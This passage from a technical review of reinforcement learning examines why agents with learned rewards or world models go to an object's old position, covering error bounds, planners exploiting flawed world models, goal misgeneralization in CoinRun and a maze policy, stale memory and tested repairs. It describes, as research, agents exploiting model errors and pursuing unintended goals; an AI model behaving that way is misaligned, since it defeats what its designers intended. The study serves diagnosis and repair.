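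The bound has two practical weaknesses. First, ε is the largest error on any state, so it can be large even when the average error on test data is low. Second, L can be very large. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 as the cup moves one millimetre onto the tray, L is at least 1,000 per metre, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use.

A faulty world model may also generate states that could never occur, such as a table with two copies of the same cup, and the right reward for such a state isn't obvious. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) derived an error bound that accounts for the reward model's behavior on states generated by the world model. Training the reward model to account for those states sometimes improved control dramatically.

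### How errors grow over a long plan

Because each prediction is the starting point for the next one, errors can accumulate. Let eₖ be the distance between the imagined and real states after k steps. Suppose the world model adds an error of at most ε_F at each step and multiplies existing errors by at most L_F. Then eₖ₊₁ ≤ L_F · eₖ + ε_F, and repeating this gives

eₖ ≤ L_Fᵏ · e₀ + ε_F · (1 + L_F + … + L_Fᵏ⁻¹).

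Outdated information enters through the starting error e₀, for example when a camera has lost sight of the cup or the agent's memory is old. This table uses e₀ = 0.3 metres, ε_F = 0.01 metres and the same reward model as before.

| L_F | Largest state error after 10 steps | Largest reward error at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 m | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 2.12 m | 4.28 |

A cup that stands still on a table is like the middle row, since nothing in the prediction moves the imagined cup back to its real place. If L_F is 1 and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the error in the total return over H steps is at most

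L · e₀ · H + L · ε_F · H(H − 1)/2 + ε · H.

For 10 steps this comes to 6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 7.4, mostly because the cup's starting position is outdated. For 20 steps it is 12 + 3.8 + 1 = 16.8. The middle term, which comes from the world model's mistakes, grows with the square of the horizon and eventually becomes the largest. In a short plan, though, looking at the table again would help much more than improving the world model.

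These are upper limits, and real errors may not grow at all. Song and Cai tested six kinds of learned world model on graphs, where points represent things such as tools or tasks and connections represent how they are related. For five of the six, the median error was lower after 32 steps than after one. The sixth model's error started large and grew. But on all seven types of graph, the loss from planning with the world models was much larger over 32 steps than over one, so a small final prediction error did not guarantee good plans.

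### When an imperfect world model reverses a choice

A large error does no harm if the planner still chooses the right plan. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by the order in which models rank policies. Take a fixed reward, the true dynamics T and a world model T′. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

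J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

where J is the expected return. In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better according to the world model.

They prove that this is almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. If the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it, then T and T′ are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

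The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return under model T and lowers it under model T′, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank all policies the same way. The same argument applies to two reward functions in a fixed environment, such as the true reward and a learned reward that ranks policies differently.

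The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large. The researchers therefore add a tolerance ε and count a reversal only if both differences in return exceed it. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that T and T′ assign to any set of next states, for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur if 1/(1 − γ), the effective planning horizon, is at most

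H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, which is within the limit. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps and raises the maximum return from 10 to 100. Even if ε rises in proportion, from 1 to 10, δ must be about 0.001 or less for that horizon to be safe.

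One badly outdated prediction is enough to make the guarantee useless. Suppose the state contains only the gripper's position, and the world model has learned that closing the gripper at 0.2 metres picks up the cup. Once somebody moves the cup, this prediction is always wrong, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The formula is tight, meaning that any longer horizon is unsafe for some pairs of models with the same δ, though it may be safe for others.

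Learning a reward from imagined clips can make exploitation worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined routes through a maze, where one takes seven steps and the other takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the shorter one, which would teach the reward model to value an impossible shortcut. In the paper's method, people judge which route is more realistic, and their answers are used to correct the world model instead.

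### Plans as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a network give a confident but wrong answer. For example, an image classifier might label a mosaic of coloured blocks a cat. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show that a planner can produce the same kind of input. Their planner uses released world models, which predict compressed descriptions of future images, to search for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to a goal image. It therefore scores actions by distance to the goal, not by a learned reward.

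In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The cross-entropy method (CEM) planned its route over 30 iterations, sampling 300 action sequences in each and drawing the next samples from a distribution fitted to the best 30. The researchers executed the current plan after every iteration. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% in a longer run of 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

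This gives a simple test for a planner. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0 to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

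The world model's own predictions did little to help identify the bad plans. On Wall, the predicted distance separated plans that failed from plans that worked with an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Limiting actions to the range seen in training reduced the adversarial rate only to 37%.

The cause on Wall was a labelling error. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the world model learned to underestimate the agent's movements. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the model with corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the adversarial rate fell to 5%.

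They also developed a repair that doesn't require finding such errors. Their round-trip check uses a small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the actions that would lead from one to the other. It estimates only the sum because these models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions have the same result. If a plan's five actions add up to 10 but the network estimates 6, the mismatch is (10 − 6)² = 16. The check averages the mismatches over the plan and adds a proportional penalty.

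| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without check | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing an object | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
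| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time in the two tasks where the team measured it. It is worth using only when the adversarial rate is high, as the last two rows show. The gains are also smaller if the agent observes again and replans partway through. With replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81% in the cube task, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall.

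Tian and colleagues expect planners to exploit learned rewards in the same way, but their check would probably not catch a reward for reaching a cup's old position. A robot arm can move to the empty spot, so the planned actions and predicted states would agree.

### Which prediction errors change the decision

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) deliberately put errors into different parts of a world model. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state matter for this task, including the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

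One world model made errors only in the distractions, and another made them mostly in the task-relevant numbers. Their total errors were almost identical, at 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first model and 37% with the second. Across 55 world models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant prediction error, which is the average squared error in the task-relevant numbers over ten predicted steps. Planning further ahead made errors in those numbers more harmful, while errors in the distractions remained harmless.

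Most of these models had artificial noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven that the researchers trained from data. An additional model was trained only on random actions, which rarely included picking up a key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. The planner therefore never predicted that the agent would get through the door, and it never succeeded.

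The planner in this study used the true reward. Of the experiments in this section, only those by Bakshi and Bose used a reward learned from preferences. Song and Cai tested learned dynamics, as did Tian and colleagues, who scored plans by their distance to a goal. Few experiments have directly tested planners whose learned reward depends on an object's old position, and the studies of dynamics are only indirect evidence about such planners.

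A learned reward can also make a harmless prediction error harmful. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model may respond to features correlated with irrelevant parts of the state, so errors in those parts can affect the plan. They tested something similar by changing the task so that the colour determined which of two goals was safe. Errors in predicting the colour had made no difference before this change, but afterwards they reduced success from 97% to 82%. The same errors could influence the planner's choice if the colour had merely coincided with success in a reward model's training data, even though the true reward did not depend on it.

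## When an agent goes to an object's old position, is the reward at fault?

Suppose a robot trained with a cup that always stood 0.2 metres from the edge of the table. The cup now stands at 0.6 metres, but the robot still reaches to 0.2 metres. There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What has gone wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The learned reward gives a higher return for going to the empty spot than for fetching the cup | Train new agents on the same learned reward, with the cup in varied places |
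| Policy | The reward is right, but the policy has learned to go to a place and not to the cup | Train new agents on the true reward, with the cup always at 0.2 metres |
| Memory | The agent's record of the world still puts the cup at 0.2 metres | Correct or delete the record and run the same policy again |

Ngui's group examined the learned cost itself and found it was high around objects' initial positions, so those errors are clearly in the reward. An engineer who has only watched the robot can't tell whether the reward is at fault.

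### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learned the wrong goal even though they trained on a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This differs from losing those skills, as when an agent walks into walls.

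Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward, and an engineer can tell them apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The score is high if the reward was badly chosen and low if the agent's goal misgeneralized.

To make the definition precise, the researchers compare whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a policy without any goal. In a small grid, one policy kept going to the square where the goal used to be. They calculated a 99.99% probability that this policy was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed.

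Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to follow the coin anywhere.

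CoinRun also shows why an engineer should not confuse a reward with a value estimate. The reward was correct, but the critic, a second network used in training to estimate future reward, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The policy didn't follow the critic. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

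### The mouse and the cheese

The same group trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. During training, the mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

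Here the fault clearly lay in the policy. The reward was correct, since it depended on reaching the cheese and not the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers' longer web article, reports that the network had no memory of earlier images, so it could not have been remembering where the cheese had been.

The researchers tested the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that area. Each maze had a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes and headed for the corner in many of the others. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers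 accounted for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse can reach the cheese.

They then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's position. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. The network therefore had the cheese's current position available, even in a maze where the mouse went to the corner.

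The researchers checked that the eleven channels affect behaviour by replacing the channels' contents with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also some other information. The gap was much smaller when averaged over all squares of 30 mazes, where move probabilities changed by 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place.

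The researchers could often redirect the mouse by changing a single number out of 32,768. They set one entry in channel 55 to a high value, as if the cheese were at that spot, and measured the typical probability of each correct step towards the spot. This averaged 0.647 over all target squares in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. At 0.647 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right.

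The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. A similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the corner when added, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The two changes that failed are the ones that would have corrected the mouse's behaviour.

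Robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations make similar mistakes without a reward model. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and still closed the gripper where the bottle usually stood when the bottle was gone. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested π0.5, a policy that works from images and written instructions, on soup, ketchup and butter at six new places. The robot reached each object in at least 90% of trials at three of the places, and never at the other three. A robot that misses an object may be going to the old place or may be unable to reach the new one, so a tester should record where the gripper ends up.

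### What an agent keeps from earlier training

An agent might also value an old place because it was the right place earlier in training. Brown and Young studied this with colours and shapes instead of places in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Their agents learned to find one object in a maze, such as a red diamond, and most then trained on a second object. The reward was correct at both stages. The researchers tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair.

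The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, with one score per object, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining clear-cut pairs. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened that feature and the agent learned less about the new feature.

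The researchers explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's value is high enough, then stops. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
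| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so the second stage adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross. Diamond keeps its 0.5, so the agent will prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it last trained on a cross.

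The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others. With additional agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87.1%, so order made little difference overall.

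If places work like colours, retraining a robot with the cup on the right may not remove its attraction to the left. In the model, an unrewarded object in the maze lowers the value of its features, so it may help to let the robot visit the old place without a reward. But Brown and Young did not test places, and they trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one training method.

### When the map is out of date

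An agent with a good policy can still go to the wrong place if its map is outdated. Sun and Zhang tested this in *When Memory Lies* (August 2026), using language models that can also read images. The task was FrozenLake, in which an agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice without stepping into a hole. About a quarter of the squares start as holes.

The model receives a memory with one sentence for each of the 64 squares, for example that a square is frozen ice and safe to walk on. The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, without changing the memory. They used three patterns:

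- 5 to 7 changes scattered over the grid before the agent starts
- 12 to 16 attempted changes in local clusters before the agent starts, which left about 9 entries out of date on average
- 2 changes at a time while the agent is moving, with a 70% chance of a change every five steps

At every step, the model also receives the whole current grid, which is always correct. An outdated entry therefore contradicts the grid but doesn't hide a hole from the model.

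Four models navigated from a text description of the grid, with 250 episodes per condition. In the filtered condition, called OMCD, the same model first checked the memory against the current grid, ten entries at a time, and deleted those it considered outdated. The table gives death rates for the clustered changes.

| Model | Outdated memory | No memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% |
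| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |

The effect is largest in GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, and small in Qwen. In one GPT-4o episode, the memory listed a square as safe although it had become a hole, and the agent walked into it at step 9. After the filter deleted that entry, the agent took a detour and reached the goal at step 26.

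The researchers also gave GPT-4o a memory with exactly the outdated entries removed. In the two harder patterns, it succeeded 18 to 24 percentage points more often than with the full memory, so the outdated entries, rather than the extra text, had lowered its success rate. But it did no better than with the ordinary filter, so the remaining deaths had another cause, probably GPT-4o's poor choice of moves.

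Filtering is harder with images. The researchers measured how well six models, including two small InternVL3 models, detected outdated entries. A score of 1 means a model found all of them without false alarms. The four larger models averaged above 0.88 with text. With a picture of the same grid, Qwen still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. GLM flagged "safe" entries as outdated about equally often whether the square was a hole (4.5%) or ice (5.0%), so it was hardly using the picture.

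Similar tests exist for robots that have to find objects. *OmniNav* (2026) describes a robot that maps a building and later has to find an object that has moved. The robot deleted the old entry and found the object when memory updates were on, but drove to the old location and failed when they were off. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that DynaMem, a system that updates its map, picked up and dropped off objects successfully 70% of the time in changing scenes, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. Even DynaMem's map shows a moved object at its old location until the robot looks there again.

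The distance of the move matters in such a test because a short move can make an outdated memory look harmless. In *Learning to Evolve* (2026), researchers moved the target by more than 1.5 metres and counted arrival at the old coordinates as a failure. A humanoid robot without memory updates could still succeed if it saw the object from the old location.

### Training new agents on the old reward

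The relearning test checks the reward itself. An engineer freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and measures the new agent's true return. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used this test to study rewards learned from preferences.

In preference learning, the reward model and the agent that gathers clips of its behavior often train in alternating rounds. Researchers had mostly judged the reward model by how well that agent behaved after training. But the agent trained on many earlier versions of the reward model, and the final version alone may not be able to train a new agent from scratch.

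McKinney's group tested this in HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. A program made 2,000 comparisons based on the true reward, and the researchers varied only how long the data-gathering agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the data-gathering agent trained longer, it earned a higher true return, but the new agents earned a lower one.

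A plausible but untested explanation is that the comparisons covered different ranges of running quality. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A new agent runs badly at first, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad running from slightly less bad running. The effect did not appear in a simple 10-by-10 grid.

Their second task was a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The data-gathering agent mostly stayed in that room, which left few clips of the outer room. The reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards to squares in the outer room. Some new agents did much better than the data-gathering agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

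Averaging the outputs of five reward networks removed these failures, and every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had gathered its data. Suppose a square in the inner room correctly gets a reward of 10, and one network wrongly gives an outer square 14. If the other four networks give the outer square 3, 2, 1 and 0, its average is only 4, and the agent stays inside. The ensemble made little difference to the data-gathering agent, so the improvement was noticeable only in the relearning test.

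Averaging can't remove a mistake that all five networks share, such as valuing a spot where the cup always stood.

Results since then have been mixed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones in a two-legged walking task, but some did better in a four-legged one. In a related experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), researchers froze a reward model early and kept training the same agent. The agent matched one with the true reward in five of seven tasks. This is a weaker test because the agent did not start again from scratch.

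### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the earlier robot, which reaches to 0.2 metres although the cup is at 0.6, was trained on a learned reward and keeps a map of where it last saw things. In 50 trials, it goes to the empty spot 40 times. An engineer could run four tests, starting with the one that takes the least work. The results here are invented.

1. Refresh the memory. The engineer deletes the old map entry and any earlier video, and enters the cup's current position. The robot still goes to the empty spot 38 times, so the outdated map explains few of the failures, if any.
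2. Move the object. The engineer tries the cup at 0.4 and 0.8 metres and then removes it. The robot goes to 0.2 metres each time, so it is attracted to that place and isn't just failing to reach 0.6.
3. Score both paths with the learned reward. The engineer steers the arm by hand to record a successful delivery to the tray at step 10, and compares it with a path that reaches the empty spot at step 3 and stays there. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for the delivery and 0.02 for each step at the empty spot. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery returns 0.35 and the empty spot 0.02 · 7.29 = 0.15. The reward does respond to the old place, but it still favours the delivery.
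4. Swap in the true reward. The engineer trains new agents on it, with the cup at 0.2 metres in every episode as before. When the cup is then at 0.6, they also go to 0.2.

The evidence still fits the explanation that the policy is at fault. Memory made almost no difference, the learned reward scores the right path higher, and agents with a correct reward make the same mistake. The engineer should vary the cup's position while training the policy and can probably keep the reward.

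If the bonus at the empty spot were 0.1 per step, staying there would return 0.73 and the reward would be at fault. The change comes at a bonus of about 0.05. But test 4 could still have the same result, because a policy can learn the place from any reward if the cup never moves. To separate the two faults, the engineer also has to train agents with the cup in varied places. If training goes well, the new agents should end up here when the cup is at 0.6:

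| Reward for new agents | Cup always at 0.2 m in training | Cup in varied places in training |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Possibly the old spot | The cup |
| Learned reward, bonus 0.02 | Possibly the old spot | The cup |
| Learned reward, bonus 0.1 | The old spot | The old spot |

A relearning test with the cup always at 0.2 metres could therefore make a good reward look faulty. Varying the cup's position gives a clearer result, provided that agents trained on the true reward pass that version of the test.

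Comparing two recorded paths also can't fully rule out a fault in the reward, because a third path might score higher than both. Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy under the learned reward, as Tien's group did, has the same limit. If the reward model reads earlier video frames, the test also needs some recordings in which the cup moves partway through, as the laptop did in the earlier example.

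If a robot plans using its reward, an engineer can test that reward without retraining the robot. The engineer corrects the robot's map, replaces the learned reward with the true one, and lets the robot plan again. If the robot now fetches the cup, but goes back to the empty spot when the engineer restores the learned reward, the learned reward is at fault. This test doesn't work on a robot that only runs a trained policy, because that robot no longer uses the reward.

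## Which repairs have been tested, and how well do they work?

If the learned reward is at fault, an engineer can change the feedback it learns from, the inputs it receives, how its network represents those inputs or, for a prompted model, the prompt. Most evidence on these repairs comes from simulators.

### Asking people for their reasons

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, adds a short reason to each preference label, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model with fixed weights converts the reason into a vector, ψ, and the task description into another, θ. A trainable encoder converts each trajectory into a third vector of the same length, φ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ.

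ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = [(φ·ψ)/(ψ·ψ)] ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.

Suppose each list has two entries, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). The robot picks up a large red cube in clip A and a small blue one in clip B, and a person prefers A because its cube is larger. If the encoder gives φ = (1, 3) for A and (1, 1) for B, the rewards are 2.6 and 1.4, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the right choice with 77% probability. But the whole difference comes from the second entry, which has nothing to do with the stated reason. Training therefore uses three penalties:

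- The reason loss is the usual preference loss, computed from r∥ alone. Both clips have r∥ = 0.8, so the predicted probability is only 50%, and training has to increase the difference along the direction of the reason.
- The consistency loss is the squared difference between the two values of r⊥, here (1.8 − 0.6)² = 1.44. It pushes the remainders towards the same value.
- The ratio penalty applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward's total size, which keeps the model from moving the entire reward into r∥.

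A looser version replaces the consistency loss and only encourages the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥.

Even with these penalties, the encoder can place redness along the direction of the reason, because redness explains this comparison as well as size does. Training on several tasks together makes this mistake harder. In the experiments, the reason was the same in both tasks, but the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so the preferred clips had size in common but not colour.

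A program generated 1,000 comparisons per task and always preferred the clip with the larger cube. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model still scored the correct clip higher, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Picking, usual colours | Picking, swapped | Placing, usual colours | Placing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 98.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
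| Both tasks, no reasons | 95.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reason as an extra training target | 94.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 96.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 80.7% |

The rise from 54% to 82% is a factor of 1.5, and the gain was larger when the models worked from images. In the swapped picking task with images, an ordinary model picked the right clip only 16.7% of the time, so it was mostly following colour. ReCouPLe reached 70.7% with two training tasks and 96.0% with four. However, with four tasks and no images, ReCouPLe scored 86.0% on pulling the larger cube, compared with 90.7% for joint training without reasons.

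Providing reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was nearly enough, with 78.3% accuracy on the swapped picking task. The looser version did better when the reasons varied from one comparison to the next. In one test, the background colour had been correlated with the preferred clips. After a colour swap, the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two pushing tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version and 23% and 11% for ordinary training.

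The researchers also trained the rewards on three related tasks and tested them on a new one, picking up and placing a puck. Including reasons raised accuracy from 54.7% to 66.3%, a useful gain, though guessing would give 50%. Policies trained on the rewards performed up to twice as well.

A program wrote all the reasons, and the method assumes they are reliable. A person who says "because it went to the left cupboard" would teach the reward function to favor a place, even if they wanted the cup inside.

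### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

Demonstrations are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose somebody guides a robot arm across a table ten times with a cup of coffee. The cup stays upright every time, but passes the laptop at anything from 5 to 50 centimetres. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the coffee. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate level of attention βᵢ for each feature:

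probability of trajectory τ ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in the person's true reward. If βᵢ is 0, the demonstrations fit every value of θᵢ equally well.

In their method, a language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The program then measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. The robot names the feature that people seem to have neglected, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that account for it. When the program learns the reward, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old, and does the reverse for the other features.

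In simulation, up to five targeted demonstrations usually recovered the reward faster than demonstrations about randomly chosen features. A study with twelve people and a real robot arm gave a weaker result. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour.

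Even this small gain depended on the weights. Without them, the demonstrations from the first group also made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Participants didn't find this method less work or clearly prefer it. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the program can detect neglected features from people's demonstrations.

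The method also starts from a list of features such as "distance to the laptop", so it is already told that the laptop matters, rather than the place where it sits. If the list also included "distance to 0.30 metres" and the laptop never moved, both features would vary by the same amount. A feature that stayed constant only because nobody changed the scene would look as if people had controlled it carefully. Scene edits, where the person moves the laptop, avoid both problems.

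### Removing inputs and using relative positions

An engineer who knows that an input is irrelevant can remove it. This worked well in Reacher, but it can remove something the reward needs, such as the food in Feeding. Using relative positions keeps a network from storing coordinates, but the network can still use a motionless cup as a landmark. Re-rendering images with the unnamed objects back in their original positions is more selective because it keeps the named object's movement, but it requires a simulator.

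### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward learned from demonstrations can also go out of date because the environment's dynamics change. For example, on the line of three places from the section on shaping, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 5 at B, a reward model might learn that moving right from A earns 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, because this action leads to B. If somebody then puts a barrier between A and B, moving right leaves the robot at A, but the model still gives 4.5 for the action. Under the model, the discounted return from pushing against the barrier forever is 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, although the true return is 0.

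Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, can separate the reward from such shaping. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier's estimate that a transition came from the expert is

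D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The network g is the learned reward, which receives only the state, and h absorbs the shaping. Once the policy matches the expert, f equals the expert's advantage, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state. Matching the terms gives g = r and h = V, each up to a constant. The engineer then discards h and trains new agents on g.

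This exact recovery assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that each action has only one possible outcome. A more general theorem allows random outcomes. It applies if a state-only reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the training environment and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it has the right optimal policy in a task that never ends, however the dynamics change.

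On the line, B leads to A, B and C, so all three are linked. On a chessboard where a piece must move to a neighbouring square of the other colour every turn, no square leads to both colours. No chain joins black squares to white ones, so the theorem doesn't apply. Fu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

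"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method by changing the environment after the reward had been learned. The first test moved a maze wall to block the old route. Only agents trained on the state-only version of the learned reward, which ignores the agent's actions, consistently reached the goal. The second test disabled and shrank the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Training on the state-only reward produced a new way of crawling and a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for a policy learned by imitation before the change.

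In the later PointMaze experiment by Gleave's group (2020), however, agents trained on a state-only reward from this method did badly even in the original maze. The theorem applies only to a reward that explains the expert perfectly, and training may not find one. Restricting the reward to states is also a drawback when the true reward depends on actions or on the past, as in the key-and-door task.

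A state-only reward also doesn't solve the problem of the moved cup. The gripper's position is part of the state, so the reward can be high whenever the gripper is at 0.2 metres. If the cup always stood there in the training environment, the guarantee doesn't cover states with the cup elsewhere, because those states never occurred.

### Translating new objects into familiar ones

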